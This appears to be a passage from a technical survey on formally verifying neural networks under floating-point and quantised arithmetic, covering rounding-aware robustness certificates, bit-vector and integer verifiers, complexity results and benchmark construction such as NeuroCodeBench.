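Two libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes make eight environments. With five versions of each library, ten chips and four batch sizes, there would be 400, without counting compilers, number formats and the settings that determine which routine a library calls. New versions and chips keep arriving, so any list of environments is soon out of date.

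Passing in the eight sampled environments is weak evidence about the others. Even if the eight had been a random sample of all environments in use, eight passes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 31% of those environments. The sample was not random, and the results are not independent, because environments that share a library may well perform additions in the same order. Such statistics don't help against a hostile builder, who can read the list of tested environments and choose a trigger that none of them contains.

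VNN-COMP avoids the problem by checking every counterexample in one fixed environment, which makes the contest repeatable. But if someone entered one of Szász and colleagues' networks, a "safe" verdict could be accepted or rejected depending on whether that environment triggered the failure. The score would then depend on the organisers' choice of software as much as on the quality of the verifier.

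Jia and Rinard suggested instead that verifiers state what they require of the implementation for their results to hold. A benchmark could grade these conditional verdicts by running the network only in environments that meet the stated conditions. This replaces an open-ended search with a check that the developer can make for one machine, for instance by using FPRev, the tool that *TAO* cites, to measure the order in which the machine adds numbers. The developer has to repeat the check after every update that might change the order. A verifier could also state conditions so narrow that no machine meets them, so the benchmark would have to report how many real environments each verdict covers.

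They also propose making the environments produce the same results. Suppose every weight is a multiple of 1/64 and every number that enters a layer is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/1,024, and so is the exact sum. If rounding errors always change the computed sum by less than half that step, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/1,024 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of additions. The developer still has to prove that the rounding error stays within this limit, and the coarser network is a new reference model that needs its own safety proof.

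### Later work

Papers published since mid-2025 have approached the problem in other ways. Murray, whose altered digit classifier appeared in the previous section, attacked a different certifier and also obtained false certificates. This result independently supports the general finding but does not repeat the ten-configuration experiment. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot start from the same gap between theoretical soundness and what verifiers do in practice. They propose building verifiers on constraint programming, a family of methods that narrow the possible values of each variable until only those consistent with the constraints remain. Such a tool would pass the tests in this section only if its constraints described the deployed program's rounded arithmetic, including every order of additions the program might use.

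## Safety proofs that allow for rounding

The planted failures in the previous section are possible because a proof about real numbers doesn't account for rounding. One fix is to keep that proof, separately bound how much rounding can change the network's output, and check that the safety margin is still large enough when this error is included. Murray does this for local robustness.

### The certificate over the real numbers

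A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The function 3x, for instance, has the constant 3. In a classifier, the quantity to watch is the lead, the winning score minus a competitor's. If the lead at an input is m and the input can move by a distance of up to ε (the radius), the lead can shrink by at most L·ε. So the class cannot change if, for every competitor,

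m > L·ε.

To find L, a certifier computes the spectral norm of every layer except the last. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of these norms limits how fast the last layer's input can change. The lead depends on that input through the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer, so the certifier multiplies the product by the length of this difference to get a valid L. It does this once per network, and checking an input afterwards takes milliseconds.

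Even such a simple check can go wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. A bug made the certifier compute a constant that was far too small. The certifier certified at least 98.42% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

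Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier that calculates with exact fractions, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof covers the certifier's code but establishes only theoretical soundness, because its specification describes the network in real arithmetic. They left floating-point execution for future work.

### Why a running network needs a second bound

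The function g(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x over the reals, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 1 gives 0, as in the earlier example. The next representable input, about 1.00000012, puts the first sum just past the halfway point between two representable numbers, so the sum rounds up and g returns 2. The output changes by about 17 million times as much as the input.

Murray concludes that floating-point execution is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Strictly, a largest ratio of output change to input change exists, since a format contains finitely many numbers, but using that ratio, 17 million, as the Lipschitz constant would make the check fail almost everywhere. It is better to keep the real-number constant and subtract an allowance for rounding.

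For example, a very small network could have one input x, one hidden neuron h = max(0, 3x) and two scores, A = 0.75h and B = 2. For positive x, A's lead over B is 2.25x − 2, so L = 2.25. At x = 1, the lead is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, L·ε is 0.225, so the real-number check passes by 0.025.

Each multiplication has a relative rounding error of at most u, which depends on the number format. Computing h can therefore add an error of up to 3xu. Multiplying by 0.75 scales that error to 2.25xu and can add about 2.25xu more, for a total of about 4.5xu. The certifier has to subtract this error twice, because rounding may have raised the lead it measured at x = 1 (by up to 4.5u) and may lower the running network's lead at a nearby input (by up to 4.95u, since that input could be as large as 1.1). The check passes if 0.025 is greater than the sum, 9.45u.

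| Format | u | Rounding allowance | Left over from 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.0000006 | 0.0249994 |
| 16-bit IEEE | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.0046 | 0.0204 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 significant digits) | 2⁻⁸ | 0.0369 | −0.0119 |

The bfloat16 network fails the check, which leaves open whether it is safe. A further test shows that it is. Multiplying by a positive weight and rounding never reverses the order of two inputs, so it is enough to test the smallest allowed input, 0.90234375, where A comes out as 2.03125.

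If ε increases to 0.109375, the real-number check still passes, because L·ε is 0.246, less than the lead of 0.25. But at x = 0.890625 the exact A is 2.0039, which bfloat16 rounds to 2, a tie with B. If the program breaks ties in favour of B, the class changes and the real-number certificate is false.

### Many layers, and overflow

For a full network, Murray carries two numbers through the layers: r, a limit on the size of the layer's exact output, and D, a deviation bound for that layer. Sizes and distances are Euclidean, the square root of a sum of squares. At the input, r is the size of x plus ε, and D is zero because the network receives the input exactly. Each layer with weights W and biases b then gives

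new r = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

new D = α·D + β

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and ‖b‖ the size of the list of biases. The factor α, slightly larger than ‖W‖, covers the growth of errors from earlier layers. The term β covers the layer's own rounding and grows with r, with u and with the number of products that each neuron adds. It uses the bound that holds for every order of additions. In the last layer the two scores round separately, so the certifier assumes that their errors push the lead in the same direction.

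These formulas don't hold if a result exceeds the largest number in the format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits, because the program then gets infinity. So before computing D for a layer, the certifier checks that no product or sum in it can get that large for any input within ε. This check depends on the computed numbers entering the layer, whose size is at most r + D, so the certifier alternates between checking for overflow and computing D. If any overflow check fails, it issues no certificate.

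### Where the false certificates are

Murray first searched for false certificates at any input, using the Dafny certifier and the three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated it. The networks classify digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The search started from a test image, found a point with a different class, and repeatedly halved the gap between them to approach the boundary between the classes. It then looked near the boundary for a certified point with a differently classified point inside its certified radius.

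It succeeded on all three networks, and Murray stopped after 30 cases for each. The false certificates had radii from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, from about 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic, and below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic. A Lipschitz certificate is usually conservative, because L overestimates how fast the lead can fall, but the overestimate is not reliably large enough to offset rounding errors.

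The radii people normally use are far larger: 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. There, as mentioned earlier, Murray's search around the test images refuted no certificate on the three ordinary networks, but it did on the digit classifier with altered weights. Murray altered the other two networks in the same way, adding 3 million for Fashion MNIST and 4 million for CIFAR-10, and the search refuted more certificates:

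| Altered network | Refuted certificates | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

Each altered network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The counts are lower limits because the search can miss counterexamples. The search used only images with 8-bit pixel values, so restricting the network to real image files would not have prevented the failures.

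A benchmark should score ordinary networks and worst cases separately. Ordinary networks show how often an honest user gets a false certificate, which is rarely, if ever. Worst cases test whether a "safe" result is always correct, which matters when someone else supplies the weights. Averaging the two together would hide the failures, because a few hundred false certificates would barely change a score based on tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

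Murray's counterexamples can serve as test cases with known answers, since exact arithmetic confirmed each one. A sound verifier must reject them all. Murray's own certifier does so, but it certifies nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii, so the benchmark must also count how many certificates a tool keeps on ordinary networks.

### What soundness costs

Murray measured this on the full test sets of six networks, including one for particle-physics data (HIGGS) and two for handwritten characters (EMNIST). The first column shows the percentage of test inputs certified without accounting for rounding, and the other columns show the percentage certified for 32-bit execution.

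| Network | Real-number check | Check with rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Before deployment, a developer can make the extra measurements by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results at an input x, plus a tiny bound on the 64-bit run's own error, replaces the worst-case estimate of rounding error at x. The 64-bit run also gives the actual size of each layer's outputs, which tightens the bound for nearby inputs.

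Without the measurements, CIFAR-10 loses 27 points, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses about one. The gap comes from the size of the inputs relative to the radius ε. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the L·ε that the real-number check already requires grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for this EMNIST network. The average rounding allowance is therefore slightly larger than the average L·ε on CIFAR-10, but 8% of it on EMNIST.

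The certifier proves nothing on any of the networks in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limit because 16-bit formats are common. However, Murray's analysis assumes that sums are also rounded to 16 bits, whereas many accelerators add 16-bit products in 32 bits.

Time is a smaller problem. A certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the network and the measurements. Tobler and colleagues needed 19 hours to compute the norms for CIFAR-10 in exact fractions, but Murray finishes in 19.5 seconds by doing the heavy multiplication in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on its rounding error.

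### The comparison with ERAN

The main existing alternative is ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes its GPU component, GPUPoly, which computes bounds layer by layer in interval arithmetic. Müller, Serre and colleagues say that GPUPoly covers every rounding mode and every order of operations. Murray assumes the claim about order is true, but it needs its own proof, because Szász and colleagues showed that intervals computed in one order can fail to contain the result of another.

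Rounding does not lower the score of GPUPoly's 64-bit version on Murray's networks. The 32-bit version verifies almost no images on four of the five image networks, partly because it also does its own calculations in 32 bits. To remove that disadvantage, Murray built a variant that calculates in 64 bits. It allows for the 32-bit rounding of products but not fully for the rounding of sums, so it is unsound and its scores overstate GPUPoly's performance. The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certifies and the network classifies correctly. Murray's 32-bit figures include the extra measurements.

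| Network | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly variant, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer, whereas Murray's method adds one allowance to the final lead. The GPUPoly variant was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

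The comparison favours Murray in one respect, because all five networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. On networks trained in the usual way, L can be so large that a Lipschitz check certifies little even in exact real arithmetic. The comparison also favours GPUPoly, which had to prove robustness only for a smaller set of inputs inside Murray's. The results are good evidence that two sound ways of accounting for rounding can differ enormously in how much computation they need, but weaker evidence about which tool would do better on other networks.

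### What a machine has checked

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. The proofs assume ten standard facts about spectral norms, besides Rocq's usual axioms, and cover sums whose terms are added in sequence. The extension to other orders of addition relies on a textbook result. Murray used AI tools to write both the proofs and the certifier. Rocq would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Without the rounding terms, it does reproduce the Dafny certifier's results on the three shared networks.

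The Dafny certifier's code is verified but assumes the wrong arithmetic, while the code of Murray's certifier is unverified, although its theory is verified for the right arithmetic. A benchmark of verifiers should therefore run the actual programs, even when a tool comes with a soundness proof.

Murray's main theorem also depends on the deployment environment, because it assumes that the chip keeps very small numbers, those below about 10⁻³⁸ in 32 bits. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces these numbers with zero at 32 bits and has no supported way to turn this off. Murray therefore ran the networks one operation at a time in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. A version of the theorem that allows for TensorFlow's behaviour barely reduces the margin, but it has been worked out only on paper.

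George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, try to combine a network's definition, its arithmetic and its verification in Lean, another proof assistant. A developer defines the network once, and Lean can interpret that definition over the reals, in 32-bit arithmetic or with intervals. Other verifiers can supply certificates, which Lean checks against the same definition. But the proof doesn't cover the GPU routines that make large networks fast, so users have to trust them.

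### How far deviation bounds reach

Murray's networks have at most twelve hidden layers. According to *LAMP* (2026), a paper on language models, worst-case rounding bounds grow exponentially with depth. *TAO* bounds the error of each operation separately because carrying the bounds through a whole deep model is impractical. These separate bounds are enough to check whether one operation ran correctly, but they don't provide the limit on the final output that a safety property needs.

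Statistical bounds on rounding error are tighter than worst-case bounds. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) studies chips that round up or down at random. For a sum of n products, the likely error grows with √n, while the worst case grows with n, a difference of a factor of 100 when n is 10,000. But a statistical bound allows a small chance of a larger error, so it cannot show that every possible output is safe.

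Some networks need no deviation bound because their arithmetic never rounds. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for a neuron's sum if all its terms are multiples of some power of two, such as 1/1,024, and their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ times that power. Every partial sum is then exact in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of addition, so a proof about real numbers applies directly to the program. Jia and Rinard's proposal for coarser weights uses a similar idea but rounds each sum back to a grid of allowed values.

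The condition suits the small networks in the study, whose weights a language model wrote from a specification, but trained weights rarely meet it. One network, which reads Roman numerals, uses weights such as 0.01, so it still needed a deviation bound. Its margin was 57 times that bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also list common settings that void the guarantee, including automatic conversion to 16 bits and Winograd convolution.

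### Fixed-point controllers

Small embedded chips often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of equal steps. With π binary digits after the point, the step is 2⁻π, and truncating a result to this format changes it by less than one step, however large the number is. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this constant limit to bound the rounding error in a verifier's own calculations. Constant limits are easier to add up than floating-point error limits, which grow with the size of the numbers. But fixed-point formats have a narrow range, and the developer must prove that no value exceeds it.

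Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use fixed-point arithmetic for networks that control a machine. Reversing the usual order, they first prove that the machine stays safe even if the controller's output is wrong by up to δ, then use a tool called Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose error stays within δ. The safety property is also stronger than one about a single output, because it requires that the machine never enter an unsafe state, however long it runs.

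Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which sets a new speed v once per second. If it can only move forwards, it must choose a speed of exactly zero at the wall, and the slightest error causes a collision. Extra precision makes the error smaller but cannot remove the problem. The robot has to be able to reverse. Their controller computes

v = 9.5 − 1/(0.01(p + 10)),

which is −0.5 at the wall. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.25, the formula gives −0.256, and an error of 0.25 in the speed still leaves the robot reversing very slowly. The proof covers errors of this size everywhere in a corridor of length 100. Daisy's 32-bit code had an error of at most 0.00000537, far less than the proof allows. With the full 0.25 available, 17 bits were enough, and the estimated running time fell from 68 to 30 clock cycles.

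The same weakness appeared in a published proof for a car's cruise control. The proof assumed the car could brake at exactly full strength, which no controller with any error in its output could do. Teuber and colleagues revised the control rules and proved the network safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for real-number arithmetic, and generating the code took another hour and a half. They did the same for two networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which needed 42 bits if every number had the same width. These networks are small, with 256 to 270 ReLUs, and the method needs an existing safety proof for the control rules.

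Publishing δ with each problem would be useful in a benchmark of deployed networks. Developers could then use any chip or number format without repeating the safety proof, as long as they proved that the resulting error stays below δ.

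## Networks reduced to a few bits

The aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues converted to fixed-point code needed 42 bits per number, but many devices offer far fewer. Tesla's self-driving chip, for instance, mainly runs 8-bit networks, according to *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a verifier for such networks. With so few bits, a rounding error can easily exceed the margin, even in a network not designed to fail.

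### How a neuron computes with integers

Integer quantisation replaces a network's real numbers with small whole numbers that share a scale. In real arithmetic, a neuron with inputs 0.65 and 0.90, weights 0.70 and 0.90, and a bias of 0.15 outputs 0.455 + 0.81 + 0.15 = 1.415. This satisfies a safety property that requires an output of at least 1.4.

A developer quantises this neuron to 6 bits, four of them after the binary point, so one step is 1/16. The developer first multiplies every number by 16 and rounds the result.

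| | Real value | Times 16 | Stored integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.65 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Second input | 0.90 | 14.4 | 14 |
| First weight | 0.70 | 11.2 | 11 |
| Second weight | 0.90 | 14.4 | 14 |
| Bias | 0.15 | 2.4 | 2 |

Clipping comes next. A signed 6-bit integer lies between −32 and 31, so all of these values fit, but a weight of 2.5 would scale to 40 and be clipped to 31, which represents 1.94. The error from clipping can be arbitrarily large, unlike the error from rounding, which is at most half a step.

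The chip then sums the products to get 11 · 10 + 14 · 14 = 306. Each product contains the scale factor 16 twice, so the chip divides the sum by 16, which gives 19.125. It adds the bias, rounds to 21 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 63, where the lower limit acts as the ReLU. The integer 21 represents 21/16 = 1.3125, which violates the property.

Integer sums are exact, so the order of additions, one of the main difficulties in the earlier sections, no longer matters if the chip adds in a wide enough register. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers needs about 27 bits, and chips usually have 32-bit registers. The rounding rule still matters. If the chip shortened each product before adding, and cut off fractions instead of rounding, the neuron would output 20 instead of 21.

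Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example in which the rounding rule decides whether the property holds. Their network computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂) and must output at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits they get about 2.69, which violates the property. This matches the result of cutting off the inputs' extra bits. Rounding the inputs to the nearest step would instead give 2.75, which is safe. A benchmark that specifies only "6 fractional bits" therefore has no definite answer here.

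### More bits are not always safer

One might hope that a property which holds at 6 bits also holds at 8, or that a proof for the real-valued network covers every version with enough bits. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that neither is true in general. Their example has seven neurons. One path through it halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2, cutting off extra digits after each multiplication. For the input 1.5 it computes:

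| Fractional bits | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With three bits, every value is exact. With two, the last step loses a digit and the output falls. With one, the first step loses a digit too, but because its result is subtracted, the output rises above the exact value. A property that requires an output of at least 0.3 would hold with one bit, fail with two and hold again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues add a rival class and report one input region where only the two-bit version is vulnerable and another where only the two-bit version is robust. So neither robustness nor vulnerability is monotonic in the number of bits, and a result at 8 bits doesn't establish the result at 6 or 10.

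They also measured this on a digit classifier with 890 neurons, which they trained in floating point and then quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two grey levels out of 256. They used Reluplex for the real-valued network and their own exact method for the quantised ones. For 56 images, at least one check timed out. The real-valued network was robust on 223 of the other 244.

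| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantised network not | Quantised network robust, real-valued network not |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 8 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of counts shows the false certificates. The 6-bit count overstates the problem, because the 6-bit network was only 73.4% accurate on these images and, by the paper's figures, seems to have misclassified at least 52 of the 61 even when they were unchanged. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught that. The results at 7 and 8 bits are more worrying because accuracy was still about 92%, against 94.7% for the original network. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 and 10, so the non-monotonic behaviour also occurs in a network that wasn't built to show it.

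A standard search method found an attack on every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about one in eight at 7 bits, so searching for attacks was not a reliable substitute for proof.

Sena and colleagues found a similar pattern in a tiny classifier of iris flowers. They checked 27 robustness properties at every width from 6 to 32 bits, and ten of them changed outcome at least once. One held at 6 bits, failed at 7, held at 8, failed from 9 to 11 and held from 12 onwards. Most outcomes stopped changing by about 12 bits, but one property failed at every width from 8 to 31 and held at 32. They suspect that such properties are close to failing anyway, so any small change can alter the outcome.

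At 6 bits, the iris network had no fractional bits left, and it passed all 27 properties. A network that coarse may hardly respond to its input, so it could be robust but useless for classification. A benchmark of deployed networks should therefore report accuracy alongside the verdicts.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss a change in a property. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed how far the prediction could differ between two students identical except for gender. The largest gap grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 21 points at 6 bits, while the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

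### Exact verification with bit vectors

Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Their formula is true when the input lies in the property's input set, every neuron follows the quantised arithmetic, and the output lies outside the allowed set. Each number is a bit vector, a fixed-length row of yes/no variables. Multiplications and additions become logical operations on those bits, rescaling becomes a right shift, and clipping becomes an if-then-else. An assignment that makes the formula true is a counterexample to the property. If none exists, the property holds for the integer program itself, so no allowance for rounding is needed.

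The encoding has to match the chip exactly, and small mismatches are easy to make. The paper defines rescaling as rounding towards zero, but a right shift of a signed number rounds down. For example, −5/4 becomes −1 under the first rule and −2 under the second. If the neuron then adds a positive bias, its output can differ by one step, so a proof for one rule does not cover a chip that follows the other.

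The way the formula groups a long sum affects the solver's speed. Adding the products one after another took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and never finished within 16 hours at higher widths. Splitting each sum repeatedly into halves cut the 6-bit time to 18 minutes and let the solver finish at 10 bits in a median of about nine hours. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons was close to the method's limit. The method proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but timed out on all of them at 7 bits.

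Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the formulas smaller. They computed the range of each neuron, then deleted if-then-else branches that no input could reach and dropped unneeded bits. They also reused multiplications, for example by shifting 3x one bit to get 6x. On a 6-bit digit classifier, the number of images solved rose from 20 to 94 out of 99 for changes of up to two grey levels, and from 1 to 54 out of 97 for changes of up to four.

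After rounding and clipping, a neuron's output changes in steps, so QVIP introduces a yes/no variable for each step and describes the network with linear constraints over integers. It passes these to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the method of Henzinger and colleagues, running both on a single processor thread and allowing two hours per image.

| Largest change (grey levels) | Smaller network, bit vectors | Smaller network, QVIP | Larger network, bit vectors | Larger network, QVIP |
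|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 98% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 6% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

According to the QVIP paper, the smaller network has 64 hidden neurons and the larger one has 32 more in a second layer. But Henzinger and colleagues, who supplied the smaller network, describe it as having both layers. If the QVIP description is right, adding 32 neurons cut the success rate from 100% to 20%.

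These results also depend on the correctness of Gurobi, which calculates in floating point. Zombori and colleagues obtained false verdicts from MIPVerify with the same solver, so an exact encoding doesn't guarantee correct verdicts.

### Is the quantised problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Since verifying networks that compute with exact real numbers is NP-complete, this suggests that rounding makes the problem harder.

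The proof translates logical puzzles of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c …" into networks. A puzzle with k "for every" variables has 2ᵏ cases to check. The network's neurons are 2ᵏ bits wide, one bit for each case, so a single bitwise operation on the outputs checks all the cases at once.

This needs two assumptions. The property must be a bit-vector formula, which can combine individual bits of the outputs, whereas most safety properties only compare sums of scores. The problem must also give the bit width in binary, so that about forty digits can describe a neuron a trillion bits wide, although no chip has neurons that wide.

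Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out what happens without these assumptions:

| What the verifier receives | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| A network already stored in its final format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An unquantised network and a bit width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

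These results assume that converting the weights takes polynomial time. The PSPACE-hard entry is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats, but its exact complexity for floating point in general is still open.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the richer properties, and Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the networks. The table supports neither explanation alone, because the problem stays in NP unless both assumptions hold. The first row applies to a network that already runs on a chip. The problem is in NP in that case because a counterexample is one input with a modest number of bits, which can be checked quickly by running the network.

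For real deployments, this theory doesn't explain why the tools are slow. A more likely reason is that an 8-bit neuron can have up to 256 flat steps, while a ReLU has only two straight pieces, which linear programming handles well.

### Verifying the C code

Unlike the tools so far, which build their own model of the arithmetic, *QNNVerifier* starts from source code. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) describe it as the first open-source tool that verifies neural network implementations with their actual number formats. It converts a network to C, and the user states the property with "assume" instructions for the input set and "assert" instructions for the allowed outputs. Another program, Frama-C, adds bounds for each neuron. ESBMC, a software verifier, then turns the code into a formula for an SMT solver. The user can choose ordinary floating point or any fixed-point format, as long as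 the whole network uses the same one.

To save time, QNNVerifier replaces curved activation functions such as tanh with lookup tables. The supplied tables are accurate to within 0.002, but the verified program differs from the deployed one unless the device uses the same tables. In the experiments by Sena and colleagues, on which QNNVerifier is based, a finer table changed one verdict from unsafe to safe. They confirmed the counterexamples from the finer table on versions of the networks without tables, but this check can't confirm the "safe" verdicts.

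The quantisation tests used very small networks, the iris classifier and one that recognises vowels in 25-pixel images. Song and colleagues also ran the tool on ACAS Xu, where it was faster than Marabou and about as fast as Neurify, two verifiers that analyse the mathematical model.

### Verify afresh, or bound the difference?

These tools all verify the quantised network from scratch. The alternative is the kind of error budget described earlier, which needs a bound on how much quantisation can change the network's output. QEBVerif, the source of the 4-bit example in that section, computes this bound by tracking the difference between the original and quantised networks layer by layer.

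In late 2026, researchers were still developing this approach on networks of the size that Reluplex handled in 2017. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write that exact methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly. They bound the quantisation error with zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how the uncertainties in different neurons depend on each other. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, in regions of five sizes around one input. The table gives the average width of the interval that contains the error. The QEBVerif figures are for its fast mode, which omits the slower refinement that tightens its bounds.

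| Region (steps of 1/256 each way) | Zonotopes | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Both methods take less than a second, but Debbas and colleagues report no margins and don't check any safety properties. Their benchmark therefore ranks the tools without showing whether any property survives quantisation.

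The zonotope widths in the larger regions are also a poor measure of quantisation's effect. At 19 steps, going from 6 to 10 bits changed them by less than 0.3%. The method bounds each network separately and subtracts the results, which can give very loose bounds. Suppose the original computes x and the quantised version x + 0.01, for x between 0 and 1. The difference is always 0.01, but subtracting the two output ranges only shows that it lies between −0.99 and 1.01. Giving both networks the same input would fix this example, but it barely helped on ACAS Xu, probably because the approximations of the two networks' activation functions still don't cancel. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) likewise reports that it is hard to bound such differences tightly with standard verifiers, and that tracking the difference itself works better when two networks have the same structure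 and similar weights.

In a benchmark of deployed networks, verifying each quantised network from scratch directly checks whether it satisfies the chosen safety property. This can find a real violation, and it can show that a quantised network is safe even if the original was not. But it does not detect changes that the property doesn't cover, and it must be repeated for every bit width.

A bound on how much the compressed network's outputs differ from the original's can be reused for any property on the same input region. But if the bound is larger than the original's margin for a property, it can't establish whether the compressed network keeps that property. *SimCert* (2026) certifies only with some probability that a compressed network behaves like the original, which is weaker than proving that it keeps a property.

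One advantage of quantised inputs for benchmark builders is that there are finitely many of them. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a region of three steps each way contains at most 7⁵ = 16,807 quantised inputs, and the largest region in the table contains at most 418 million. A computer can run the network on all of them and establish the ground truth without a verifier. This doesn't work for images, because changing each of 784 pixels by at most one level gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ possibilities.

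## Building test programs with known answers

Running a program on every possible input can establish the ground truth only when there are few possible inputs. NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark for software verifiers, covers many more kinds of program, so its builders needed other ways to establish the answers without relying on the tools under test. Version 2.0, which Manino and colleagues published in 2025 and have since revised, contains 912 C programs, each with one safety property and a label, "safe" or "unsafe". The two labels are almost equally common, so a tool that always gives the same answer is right only about half the time.

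| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | Running every input |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | Running every input |
| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | Running every input |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | Construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | Construction |
| SAT formulas | 48 | 48 | Construction |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | Construction |
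| Probability density | 22 | 13 | VNN-COMP |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | VNN-COMP |

### A test in plain C

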